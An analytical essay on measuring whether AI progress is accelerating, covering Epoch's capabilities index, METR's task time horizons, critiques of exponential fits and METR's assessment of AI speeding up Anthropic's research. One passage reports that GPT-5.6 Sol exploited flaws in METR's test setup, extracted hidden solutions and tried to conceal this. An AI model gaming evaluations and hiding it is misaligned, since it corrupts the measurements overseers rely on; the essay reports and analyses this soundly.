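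The frontier rose 12.6 points a year from o1 to GPT-5.2 Pro, roughly the calendar year 2025, and 16.4 points a year from GPT-5.2 Pro to Astra. This apparent acceleration depends on the two end points, o1 and Astra, which were both about 1.7 points above the trend line. That lowers the first rate and raises the second. If both models had been on the line, the rate would have been about 14 points a year in each period.

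The rate of improvement varies widely when measured over shorter periods. Between GPT-5 Pro in October and GPT-5.5 Pro in April, the frontier rose at 21 points a year, which fits the excitement of that winter. Over the next four months it rose at about 2 points a year, until Astra added 4.5 points at once. The records lie above the trend line at the beginning, below it in autumn 2025 and above it again in 2026. This pattern would fit a slight acceleration, but the distances from the line are no larger than the uncertainty in a single model's score.

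A large second break would be visible by now. If the pace had doubled to 28 points a year on 1 January 2026, the frontier would have reached about 175 when Astra came out, but Astra scored 167. At 18 points a year, the frontier would have reached 168. The models released up to September are therefore evidence against a doubling, but are consistent with a speed-up of about a quarter. Their scores also don't measure progress in unreleased models, which Anthropic includes in its own version of the index.

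A more recent figure suggests a faster pace. Globaia, which charts Epoch AI's data on its website, puts the frontier at 174, which is 24 points above GPT-5. That works out to 18 points a year if the record model came out at the end of November, or 21 if it came out at the beginning of October. If that figure is right, the frontier has gained 7 points since Astra in at most three months, while the trend line takes six months to rise that much.

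The reported score of 174 may be the start of a second break, but a single second-hand figure is weak evidence. Epoch AI's September projection gave a 90% chance that a new record on 12 November would fall between 164.5 and 174.05, so a score of 174 would have been above the expected range before about that date and just inside it afterwards. The scale may also have changed. Globaia gives GPT-4 a score of 122 instead of 126, and counts more than fifty benchmarks, whereas Epoch AI's *Overview* counts 41. Epoch AI may have re-estimated its scores, or Globaia may have used the score of a later version of GPT-4, which stood at 121.9 in September. If Epoch AI did re-estimate them, subtracting September's scores from the new ones would be a mistake.

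### How much scores change between editions

Epoch AI fits all models and benchmarks together, so any new result can shift old scores. In the table behind the 2024 break, Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0 and GPT-5.2 scored 152.0. By September 2026 their order had reversed, with Gemini 3 Pro at 153.1 and GPT-5.2 at 153.3. The calculated pace of improvement from GPT-5 to Gemini 3 Pro fell from 14 to 11 points a year between the two editions, although neither model had changed.

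The scale's anchors can also change. *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* assigned 150 to GPT-5 on its medium setting, but in the table behind the 2024 break, 150 is the score for the high setting. If the high setting is more capable, each point now represents slightly more progress, and every slope measured in points is slightly lower.

New benchmarks also cause revisions. While most models still score near zero on a test, its difficulty is hard to estimate, and Ho and colleagues think their method tends to overestimate it. The estimates shift when later models get middling scores, which give a better measure of difficulty. Slopes are therefore comparable only within one edition, and the newest part of the series is the most likely to change.

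### Which abilities count

The choice of benchmarks matters as much as the arithmetic, because the same progress can look steady, slowing or accelerating depending on how much weight each skill gets. Suppose models improve by 20 points a year at mathematics and 10 at agentic coding, until developers change their priorities and the two rates swap. An index that weights both skills equally rises by 15 points a year throughout. If mathematics gets three quarters of the weight, the annual rise slows from 17.5 points to 12.5, and if coding does, it speeds up from 12.5 to 17.5.

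The ECI has no fixed weights of this kind, but its mix of tests has a similar effect. Ho and colleagues note that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence. They also suspect that their set leans towards mathematics and reasoning.

This may explain why Claude Opus 4.5, which Fowler credits with the November 2025 turning point, hardly stands out on the index. It scored 150.0, level with GPT-5 from three months earlier and behind Gemini 3 Pro. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than their overall capability predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, and worse on a test of interpreting images. An index built around agentic coding would have ranked Opus 4.5 higher and might have shown a steeper rise that winter.

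Epoch AI publishes separate scores for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. According to its *Domain-specific ECI*, the way these scores are calculated makes them unsuitable for assessing long-term progress in different fields, so they cannot settle whether the frontier is speeding up. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, an outside reconstruction, models four capabilities instead of one. This gives more detail but makes the results less stable. Four of its ten runs arrived at a different solution, which moved the projected dates for overtaking top human experts by months or years.

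Epoch AI's comparison of several measures provides the most direct evidence that the speed-up was uneven. The ECI and a separate mathematics index both accelerated with reasoning models, but an index built from WeirdML alone was best fitted by a single straight line. The WeirdML data from before reasoning models cover only about a year, so an acceleration would be hard to detect. Still, the measures that accelerated concentrate on mathematics and programming, where reinforcement learning is easiest to apply because a computer can check answers automatically. The 2024 acceleration may have been smaller, or absent, in work that is harder to check.

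### What a point is worth

Score differences are meaningful only relative to the 20-point gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, so gaining 15 points in a year means covering three quarters of that gap. On any given benchmark, each extra point raises the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by a fixed percentage, which is 8% on WeirdML and 23% on ARC-AGI.

*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* raises the more basic objection that benchmark scores may show only that one model is better than another, not by how much. If so, they can't show whether progress is accelerating. Shrinking every step above 127 (about where the frontier stood in April 2024) to a little over half its size would remove the break without changing any model's rank.

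The index avoids this problem only by assuming that the logistic curve is right, an assumption that has some support. A single capability value per model accounts for an average of 71% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 results, and 81% on those with more than 40. The original scale is also simpler, since the curves on the shrunken scale would need a different shape above 127 to predict the same scores, but this doesn't make equal steps on it equally useful.

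Under this formula, a steady rise in the score can still make agents useful for some kinds of work much sooner than for others. Suppose a company automates a type of work only once an agent completes 99% of the tasks. If the success rate follows the ARC-AGI slope, going from 80% to 99% takes about 15 points, or a year at the recent pace. If it follows the WeirdML slope, it takes 40 points, or more than two and a half years.

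The rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the time horizon has some support, because Ho and colleagues found that capability accounts for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. But according to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, the rule dates from the index's launch, so it may not hold for the much longer tasks that models have attempted since.

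## Does the length of tasks that AI can finish show a speed-up?

METR's time horizon has become the best-known evidence that AI progress has sped up. It is measured in hours of skilled human work, a more familiar unit than the points on Epoch AI's index, where a score of 160 means little by itself. METR is a nonprofit of about 30 people in Berkeley. According to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, private philanthropies provide most of its funding, and the major AI companies give it free computing credits, but no money, in return for help testing their models.

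In March 2025, the best models outperformed experts on most exam-style problems but could not reliably do fairly low-skill computer work, such as that of a remote executive assistant. Exam scores were therefore a poor guide to how much work a model could take over. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, published that month, METR proposed ranking tasks by how long they take a person.

### From timed tasks to a time horizon

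The researchers first assembled a suite of 170 tasks of very different lengths from three collections. The first collection contains the shortest tasks, 66 single steps from a programmer's day that take between one and 30 seconds. The second, HCAST, covers cybersecurity, machine learning, software engineering and general reasoning. The third, RE-Bench, contains open-ended problems in machine-learning research, each meant to take an expert about eight hours. METR publishes new results on its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which now uses version 1.1 of the measurement. This version applies the same method to a larger suite of 228 tasks.

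METR then paid generally skilled programmers to do the tasks and timed them. One task, speeding up a program that tests trading strategies by rewriting parts of it for graphics chips, took them about eight hours, according to Lee. METR used the average time of the successful attempts as the task's length, and estimated the length where nobody succeeded. Naam points out that an expert in the field could be up to ten times faster, so an eight-hour task may take an expert only about an hour.

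Next, models attempt the same tasks, and a program scores each attempt. For each model, the researchers fit an S-shaped curve that relates the chance of success, *p*, to the human time for the task, *t*:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*β*(ln *h* − ln *t*)))

Here *h* is the model's 50% time horizon, because the chance is one half when *t* equals *h*. The number *β* determines how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The formula is the same as Epoch AI's, with the logarithm of human time in place of a benchmark's difficulty. Epoch AI has to infer difficulty from the models' scores, whereas METR measures human time separately. The 80% time horizon comes from the same curve and equals *h* divided by 4^(1/*β*).

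Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes on the original suite, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The first is 10.7 times the second, which gives a *β* of about 0.58. The formula then gives the model's chance of success at any task length.

| Human time for the task | Chance that Opus 4.5 succeeds |
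|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 92% |
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 71% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 43% |
| 16 hours | 33% |

Each doubling of a task's length cuts the odds of success by a third. Because the decline is gradual, a model with a horizon of almost five hours still fails nearly three in ten one-hour tasks and completes a third of 16-hour ones. The horizon is based on how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works, and an agent may finish in minutes what takes a person an afternoon.

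In the last step, METR plots the logarithm of each record model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line. The slope gives the doubling time. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026), a critique discussed below, reports that the line accounted for 98% of the variation in the original data.

The tasks are much tidier than most jobs. METR rated them for "messiness" on a scale from 0 to 16, and those in HCAST and RE-Bench averaged 3.2, with none above 8. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* notes that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. The trend was fairly consistent between METR's tidier and messier tasks, but those tasks cover only the lower half of the scale. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, adds that METR timed a very small and biased sample of people, and concludes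 that the chart has almost no bearing on whether AI will replace knowledge workers. His objections apply most strongly to the level of the horizon, which is far higher than the horizons OpenAI and Google measure in their own work. They apply less to the doubling time, because an error that inflates every model's horizon by the same factor doesn't change how quickly the horizon doubles.

### How the doubling time depends on the window

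METR's table of January 2026, which accompanied version 1.1, gave much shorter doubling times for recent models than the original seven months.

| Models included | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 (original estimate) | about 7 months | 3.3-fold |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 7-fold |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |

The rate rises as the window gets shorter, as it would if progress were accelerating, but a short window contains few models. METR's original report suggested that progress might have sped up in 2024, with task length doubling every three to five months. *METR Time Horizons* calls that estimate speculative because it rested on only six models.

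Suppose the measured horizon rises from one hour to eight within a year, which is three doublings, or one every four months. If the choice of tasks happened to suit the last model and doubled its measured horizon, the true horizon is four hours and the true doubling time is six months. If the choice of tasks instead halved the measured horizon, the true doubling time is three months. The same errors matter far less at the end of a six-year record with eleven doublings, where they change the doubling time only from 6.5 months to 7.2 or 6.

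In March 2026, METR fixed a modelling problem that had inflated the time horizons of recent models, cutting its estimates by up to 20%. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 fell from about 14.5 hours to 12. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling. At the end of a two-year window with an 89-day doubling time, it would lengthen the doubling time by only about four days. The correction therefore removes very little of the apparent speed-up, and the small number of models remains the larger problem.

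*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested another weak point, the time humans take to complete each task. METR treats these times as exact, though they may come from a few people or from an estimate. Accounting for this uncertainty changed the doubling times by less than 10% in every variant. The horizons themselves were less stable. Accounting for failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. METR has not released the data needed to test for another possible bias. If it gave the harder tasks to stronger programmers, those tasks look shorter than they are, and the true doubling time is shorter than the published one.

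The logarithmic scale of human time also leaves open whether each doubling is equally hard for AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 models and let the data determine how human time translates into difficulty for AI. He found that difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes and rises roughly in a straight line elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

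Lee's rounded figures for well-known models suggest that recent models did not move quickly through the easy stretch, so this probably does not explain away the speed-up.

| From | To | Months | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2 seconds | GPT-3.5, 30 seconds | 37 | 9.5 months |
| GPT-3.5, 30 seconds | GPT-4, 4 minutes | 12 | 4 months |
| GPT-4, 4 minutes | o1, 40 minutes | 21 | 6.3 months |
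| o1, 40 minutes | GPT-5, 3 hours | 8 | 3.7 months |
| GPT-5, 3 hours | Claude Opus 4.6, 12 hours | 6 | 3 months |

Most of the easy stretch lies between GPT-4 and o1, and frontier models took 21 months to cross it. Progress in those months was slower than the tenfold gain implies. The fast growth came afterwards, at task lengths where each doubling is harder. Fithian's result strengthens the case that progress sped up around the end of 2024, when reasoning models arrived. It also agrees with the Epoch index, which barely rose in the year after GPT-4. However, the second row shows that the horizon also grew very fast between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and then slowed, so the recent fast growth may not last.

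The evidence from the 80% horizon is more mixed. Opus 4.5 had an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, about the same as older models, even though its 50% horizon set a record. Readers commenting on *METR Time Horizons* pointed out that the 80% horizon stagnated after GPT-4, rose quickly as developers expanded reinforcement learning, and returned to its earlier slope after o3. On the 80% chart, Opus 4.6 lies on the line through o3 and GPT-5.2, so the chart doesn't show the leap that caused excitement in February 2026. One commenter noted that some METR staff suspected noise had raised the recent 50% figures.

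Two months later, Claude Mythos Preview reached about four hours at an 80% success rate, according to Naam. That is nearly nine times the figure for Opus 4.5 less than five months earlier. Even a three-month doubling time would have produced only a roughly threefold gain. Part of the difference may come from the newer task suite, and one model isn't enough to tell whether the gain was a one-time jump or the start of a steeper trend.

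### Where the measurement runs out

To estimate a model's horizon, METR needs tasks that the model usually completes and longer ones that it usually fails. The longest tasks in the suite take people about 30 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest, so METR had few failures with which to set an upper limit on its estimate. Lee reports that METR's estimate of 12 hours has a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. Going from the lower end to the upper end takes almost four doublings, which is more than two years of progress at the original pace and eleven months at the pace since 2024. METR's Joel Becker told Lee, when the estimate was 14.5 hours, that adding or removing a single task could have changed it to something like 8 or 20.

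For Claude Mythos Preview, METR reported only a lower limit, "at least 16 hours". Just five of the 228 tasks are that long, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, and METR regards measurements above 16 hours as unreliable. Longer tasks would extend the range, but METR pays at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on a 160-hour task costs $8,000 or more. Lee also doubts that many experienced programmers would take weeks off work to do one.

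Cheating added to the problem with GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. The Decoder reports that the model exploited flaws in the test setup, extracted hidden solutions and tried to conceal what it had done. METR found that it cheated at a higher rate than any other public model METR had tested. Its 50% horizon is 11.3 hours, about 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counts the cheated runs.

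The range is so wide because the success curve falls gently as tasks get longer. Suppose that in 100 runs on 16-hour tasks, a model solves 40 without cheating, cheats in 30 and fails in 30. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% if the cheated runs are excluded, and 70% if they count as successes. With the *β* of Opus 4.5, these rates correspond to horizons of 8, 26 and 68 hours.

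None of these ways of counting is clearly right. A model that cheats might have solved the task honestly without the shortcut, so counting the run as a failure may understate its ability. Leaving the run out removes more of the tasks where cheating was easy or tempting, which may differ from the rest. METR considers none of its three figures a reliable measure of what GPT-5.6 Sol can do, though it did conclude that the model was not far above the existing frontier. The time horizon therefore can't show whether progress sped up again in the middle of 2026, when OpenAI released the model.

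METR has also tried a measure without a fixed upper limit. The *expenditure horizon* is the budget at which an AI agent and human workers achieve the same improvement. Agents achieve more than people on smaller budgets and less on larger ones. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the first trial, which used a public contest to train a language model as quickly as possible. Since May 2024, volunteers have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes. METR estimated that people need about 16 hours of work, or $2,500, to make the training 1% faster.

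Six models then started from the contest's highly optimised state of March 2026, with up to $10,000 per run for computing and operating costs. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while the newer GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 achieved improvements of about 1% and 1.5%. These gains were small, and the trial covered only one project. The highest expenditure horizon was $3,300, and four of the six models had no meaningful horizon, which leaves too little data to estimate a rate of growth.

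### METR's update of November 2026

METR published its next major update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. It covers publicly available models and the abilities most relevant to AI research and development. It includes the time horizon, a set of diagnostics for it, and another modelling method that METR abbreviates as MCI. A month earlier, Fithian had recommended interpreting time horizons together with diagnostic plots, especially as benchmarks grow to include longer tasks.

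METR's update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that take people far longer than those in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which draws on a report in MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities continue to improve exponentially, but exponential growth has a constant rate, so this does not show that the rate has increased.

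Models did worse on tasks that require judgment. When METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, its researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. Models also fell short of human performance at grading philosophical arguments. According to Newsroom America, this is because reinforcement learning is hard to apply where success is poorly defined or takes a long time to appear, as in choosing a research direction.

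These results show that a test can also be too hard to measure progress. If no model produces a useful evaluation, the test cannot distinguish a model that is almost good enough from one that is nowhere near, so capability on such tasks could be rising quickly, slowly or not at all. METR's longest programming tasks have the opposite problem, because the best models solve too many of them. Progress is easiest to measure on tasks between these extremes, but it may be a poor guide to research as a whole.

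Open-ended tasks are also harder to score. A program can score thousands of coding attempts overnight, but a researcher has to read a proposed evaluation and judge whether it is good. Researchers may disagree, and their standards may change from year to year, which would make any trend in the scores unreliable. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the move towards more creative evaluations and was not surprised that the models were weak on open-ended tasks, but he said that a fuller understanding required much more work.

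### Could growth already be levelling off?

Ge and colleagues argued in February 2026 that METR's data fit a slowdown about as well as exponential growth. They fitted a single S-shaped curve, on a linear time scale, to the horizons of 15 record models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max. Such a curve steepens until an inflection point, then flattens towards a ceiling. They found the inflection point on 6 June 2025, whereas METR had placed it far in the future.

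Their second model explains why growth might have looked exponential until then. It treats a model's horizon as the product of two technologies:

*h* = *γ*₁ × *base* × (1 + *γ*₂ × *reasoning*)

The base component covers gains from more data, greater size and ordinary training. The reasoning component covers gains from reasoning training and is zero for models without it. Each component follows its own S-shaped curve over time, and *γ*₁ and *γ*₂ set how much each contributes.

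A product of this kind can keep growing steadily even as individual parts slow down. Suppose base ability doubles three times and then stops, just as reasoning begins to double the result three more times. The horizon then doubles six times at an even pace, although the first technology stopped improving halfway through. When the second one stops too, growth ends unless a third takes over. Ge and colleagues prove a version of this for any number of evenly spaced technologies. In their fit to the data, base ability passes its inflection point on 21 November 2024 and reasoning on 6 June 2026.

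The statistical support for these curves is weaker than it first appears. The single S-curve had an average squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. These errors are calculated on the ordinary scale, where a 10% error for a three-hour horizon is 18 minutes, while GPT-2's entire horizon is two seconds, so the S-curve's advantage depends almost entirely on the last few AI models. METR instead fits its line to the logarithms of the horizons, where a 10% error counts equally for every AI model. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair, that their two-part model has more parameters, and that they tested both models only on the data used to fit them. They present levelling off as a plausible alternative and don't claim to have refuted METR.

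Models released since then provide a better test. An S-curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. GPT-5 came out two months after the inflection date of June 2025 and had a horizon of about three hours, so the curve must have been below three hours at the inflection, and its ceiling must be below about six. Claude Opus 4.6 had a measured horizon of 12 hours, although its interval begins at 5. Claude Mythos Preview's was at least 16 hours, and even the lowest estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol is above 11. METR's change of suite explains some of the difference but is unlikely to explain a factor of two or three, so the single S-curve does not fit the newer results.

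The two-part model is harder to reject because it makes nearly the same predictions as METR's exponential until July 2026, but its ceiling can still be estimated. Doubling every seven months from GPT-5's three hours gives a horizon of about eight hours in June 2026. By then the base component has almost levelled off and reasoning is halfway to its limit, so the horizon can at most roughly double again, to about 16 hours. Mythos Preview reached that level in April, two months before the supposed midpoint for reasoning. METR's original exponential also underestimated progress, since a seven-month doubling would have given only about 6.6 hours in April.

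OpenAI has published how well its base models predict text they have not seen. thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that this measure hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. That supports the claim by Ge and colleagues that reasoning accounted for most of the progress in this period. But the base models improved again from GPT-5.3 onwards, with a large gain up to GPT-6.2, which would mean that progress in base models had paused rather than reached its limit. Toby Ord, who studies AI and computing power, suspects that this pattern is an artefact of the measurement, and OpenAI concedes that it had little unseen text to test on.

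Progress may still level off even though these particular curves failed, because each source of progress may still run out. An S-curve fitted to newer data would have a later inflection point and a higher ceiling. The Epoch index shows no levelling off up to September 2026, since GPT-6 Astra was slightly above the trend three months after the date at which reasoning gains should have begun to slow. Evidence from time horizons could be clearer in 2027. With a four-month doubling time, the frontier would go from 16 hours in April 2026 to 128 hours a year later, while under the two-part model it would still be close to 16. To tell these outcomes apart, METR needs many tasks that take people several weeks, and models that solve them without cheating.

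## Is AI speeding up AI development at Anthropic?

METR's time horizons mostly describe publicly available models, but METR has also examined progress inside Anthropic. In its assessment of 5 November 2026, it concluded that the company's progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in pace, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the speed-up. The evidence is stronger for the first conclusion than for the second.

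### METR's access and its limits

METR worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR wanted to know whether progress had sped up, how much AI had contributed, and whether anything would soon hinder further acceleration.

According to the extracts thezvi quotes from the assessment, Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of how efficiently its training methods used computing power, headcounts, staff surveys, counts of code, and its spending on running agents. METR also interviewed about 15 key employees on subjects agreed in advance, which excluded the most sensitive ones. Two Anthropic researchers who specialise in measuring acceleration met METR's staff frequently. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information altogether.

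In return, Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR could publish its overall conclusions and disclose whether they depended on redacted material, which they did. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR concedes that the public must therefore trust its judgement more than is ideal.

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

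thezvi takes METR to be implying that the hidden evidence makes a stronger case than the published part. That may be so, but METR also writes that much of it allowed several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations are unsure how to combine them. The redactions are thus no reason to raise or lower the estimate, only to hold it less firmly.

### How METR arrived at a doubling

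The main estimate uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. AECI uses the same method but adds Anthropic's internal tests, which make up most of its hundreds of benchmarks. It covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data.

This lets Anthropic place unreleased models on the same scale as older ones. But few results connect the public data with the internal data, so AECI scores are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's. Outsiders also cannot recalculate AECI scores. If researchers use a test, internal or public, to decide which changes to a model to keep, scores on that test may rise faster than the model's general ability.

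Since October 2025, AECI scores for Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3, because the index may be misleading in ways that a confidence interval doesn't capture.

METR gives reasons why the estimate could be too high. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani explain that the acceleration may be limited to tasks that a program or a language model can grade, and not extend to messier work. Anthropic's earlier progress may also have been unusually slow, or the index may have understated it.

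The estimated speed-up depends as much on the earlier pace as on the recent one. Suppose AECI rose by 15 points a year before October 2025 and by 28.5 points a year afterwards, which gives METR's ratio of 1.9. If the earlier pace was temporarily slow and Anthropic's normal pace was 20 points a year, the ratio is only about 1.4.

The estimate could also be too low. METR saw signs that some growth rates had risen further in recent months, and it notes that AECI has sometimes understated how much more useful a new model was in practice.

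METR's staff had not expected a large acceleration. They reasoned that new ideas get harder to find and that progress depends heavily on computing power, so some other input would have to grow remarkably fast to produce a clear speed-up. The people who worked on the assessment still disagreed at the end, but most settled on a doubling.

Anthropic probably sped up. All of METR's estimates are above 1, though the lowest is only 1.1. A doubling is a reasonable best guess for graded tasks, but an increase of a third or a half would also fit the evidence.

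### The part that unreleased models play

A few weeks before METR's assessment, Anthropic reported a speed-up of 1.7 in the system card (the technical document that accompanies a model) for Claude Haiku 5.5. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic had not released.

The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased models from 2026 by the code names METR received. Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July, Model 3 between August and September, and Model 4 between September and October.

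The increase in the estimated speed-up from 1.7 to 1.9 is small. With an earlier pace of 15 points a year, it amounts to about three points over twelve months, roughly the uncertainty in a single recent model's score on Epoch AI's index. The unreleased models matter more for the shape of the trend. If there had been only a one-time jump in the spring, later models should have returned to the old slope, and the estimated speed-up should have shrunk as more of them were added, but it grew.

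The gains from one model to the next are still uneven. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the company's August report, thezvi notes that Model 2 was ahead by only 1.5 AECI points, though it made a larger jump on a test of whether a model could substitute for a researcher. Someone looking at the AECI scores in August might have concluded that progress was slowing.

A fair comparison that includes unreleased models also has to date every model in the same way. A model usually exists for some time before its release, so if an analysis dates older models by their release and new ones by the end of their training, the new scores appear too early and the recent slope looks too steep. For example, a gain that looks like 28 points in twelve months is only 24 points a year if it actually took fourteen months.

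### How much of the speed-up came from AI?

METR is confident that training compute did not cause the acceleration, because the amount Anthropic used did not start growing faster. It estimates that AI use accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, but calls this number very uncertain.

If the contributions multiply, AI raised the pace by a factor of about 1.7 (1.9 to the power of 0.8) and everything else by a factor of about 1.1. Without AI, Anthropic would then have been improving its models only slightly faster than before October 2025.

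AI assistance explains the year's later progress better than its earlier progress. When Anthropic presented Claude Mythos Preview in April, it attributed the gains it could identify to human research. The people involved had told Anthropic in interviews that the models available to them had not helped significantly. METR also thinks that other causes played a large role in late 2025 and that AI's contribution grew over time. The 80% figure is for October 2026 and should not be applied to the previous winter.

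Anthropic rates the automation of its research and development work on a scale from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without any human involvement. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the share of work at AL4, where Claude does most of a task under human supervision, rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or AL4, so people either collaborated closely with Claude or supervised it. None had reached AL5.

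Assistance matters more than delegation at this stage, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose a project used to take 100 hours, and agents now lead 26 hours of that work and finish it in a tenth of the time. If the other 74 hours stay the same, the project takes about 77 hours, which makes it only 1.3 times as fast. To make it 1.7 times as fast, the total has to fall to about 59 hours, so people need to finish their 74 hours of work in about 56. That would require moderate help across most of the work, which fits what staff told METR about AI speeding up research mainly by assisting people.

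### Why staff reports are so much higher

Anthropic's employees report a far larger effect. In informal polls on the company's messaging system, users of its most capable internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. According to The Indian Express, this was double the gain they had estimated for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

METR treats the polls as very weak evidence because people answered with little effort, and because making individuals faster does not make the whole company faster by the same factor. METR (2026) had already found, in its review of Anthropic's February risk report, that a staff survey provided little evidence about risk. The survey had a small sample and coarse questions, and METR's previous research had shown that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

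Even if a report of 12-fold productivity is accurate, the company's overall productivity could have only doubled. If AI makes half of the work 12 times as fast and leaves the other half unchanged, all of the work together takes 54% of the original time, which is about 1.8 times as fast. The unchanged half might include waiting for experiments to finish, deciding which results to believe, or persuading colleagues to change a plan.

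Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* uses a stricter definition, under which AI makes staff four times as productive only if the company would be equally happy to give up AI and have each employee do four hours' work in every hour, including meetings and thinking. The author considered it very unlikely that Anthropic's models achieved this. Respondents may have meant something narrower, such as how fast they finish a coding task.

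The amount of code merged is a less subjective measure, but it also needs interpretation. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that this figure overstates the gain in productivity.

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, nevertheless uses it to estimate a minimum increase in a researcher's output. If a line of code is as good and as concise as it was before 2025, every standard economic model he tried implies that coding agents more than doubled that output. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions, and agents may well write longer code for the same purpose. Kwa also says that the company's overall progress rises by less than a researcher's output, because research also needs computing power.

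### R&D compute and spending

METR's finding about training compute does not rule out faster growth in the computing power that Anthropic uses for experiments. A lab trains many small models to test ideas before it commits to a large one, and it may be able to run far more of these tests even if its largest training runs grow at the usual rate. The economist Karthik Tadepalli argues that METR gives AI too much credit because this R&D compute grew along with AI labour.

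In his calculation, progress depends on both inputs:

progress ∝ labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

Labour here includes work by both people and AI. If labour and compute both double relative to their old trends, progress doubles, with labour accounting for 55% of the speed-up on a logarithmic scale and compute for 45%. If AI supplied 80% of the extra labour, it would account for 80% of 55%, or about 44%, of the whole speed-up. Compute would contribute about as much as AI, and other growth in labour would contribute the remaining 11%.

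The result depends strongly on how much R&D compute grew. The next table applies the same formula to a doubling of labour, with different amounts of additional compute.

| Increase in R&D compute beyond its old trend | Speed-up of progress | AI's share of the speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5-fold | 80% |
| 1.4-fold | 1.7-fold | 57% |
| 2-fold | 2-fold | 44% |
| 4-fold | 2.7-fold | 30% |

METR's 80% figure is therefore correct under this formula only if R&D compute stayed on its earlier trend. Anthropic gave METR data on compute, but the public version does not include enough of it to determine which row applies.

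AI labour and computing power are also hard to separate. In August, about 30,000 AI agents were running at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, and they all needed computing power. That computing power is part of the cost of AI labour, so counting it as a separate cause would understate AI's contribution. The objection is stronger for the computing power Anthropic uses for experiments, because human researchers could have used it too.

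Even on Tadepalli's figures, AI has a considerable effect. A 44% share of a 1.9-fold speed-up means that AI alone raised the pace by about a third, compared with about two thirds on METR's figures. His formula can also be used to test the staff reports. If everyone's labour became 12 times as productive, progress would be almost four times as fast even without more compute, which is above METR's whole range. To raise the pace 1.7-fold without more compute, AI would have to make labour about 2.6 times as productive, which is compatible with Kwa's minimum and well below what employees report.

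The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano make a broader objection, pointing to faster growth in spending and other inputs. Anthropic's annualized revenue grew about ninefold between the end of 2025 and the end of October 2026, which could pay for more researchers, training data and chips.

Higher spending can explain an acceleration only if it grows faster than it used to, since a laboratory may have needed to spend more every year just to keep up its old pace. Revenue had also grown about ninefold during 2025, so its growth rate rose only moderately. Revenue is an imperfect measure of research spending, though, because investors fund much of that spending and a company can change how it divides its budget. METR itself lists causes other than AI among the reasons it may have overestimated the acceleration.

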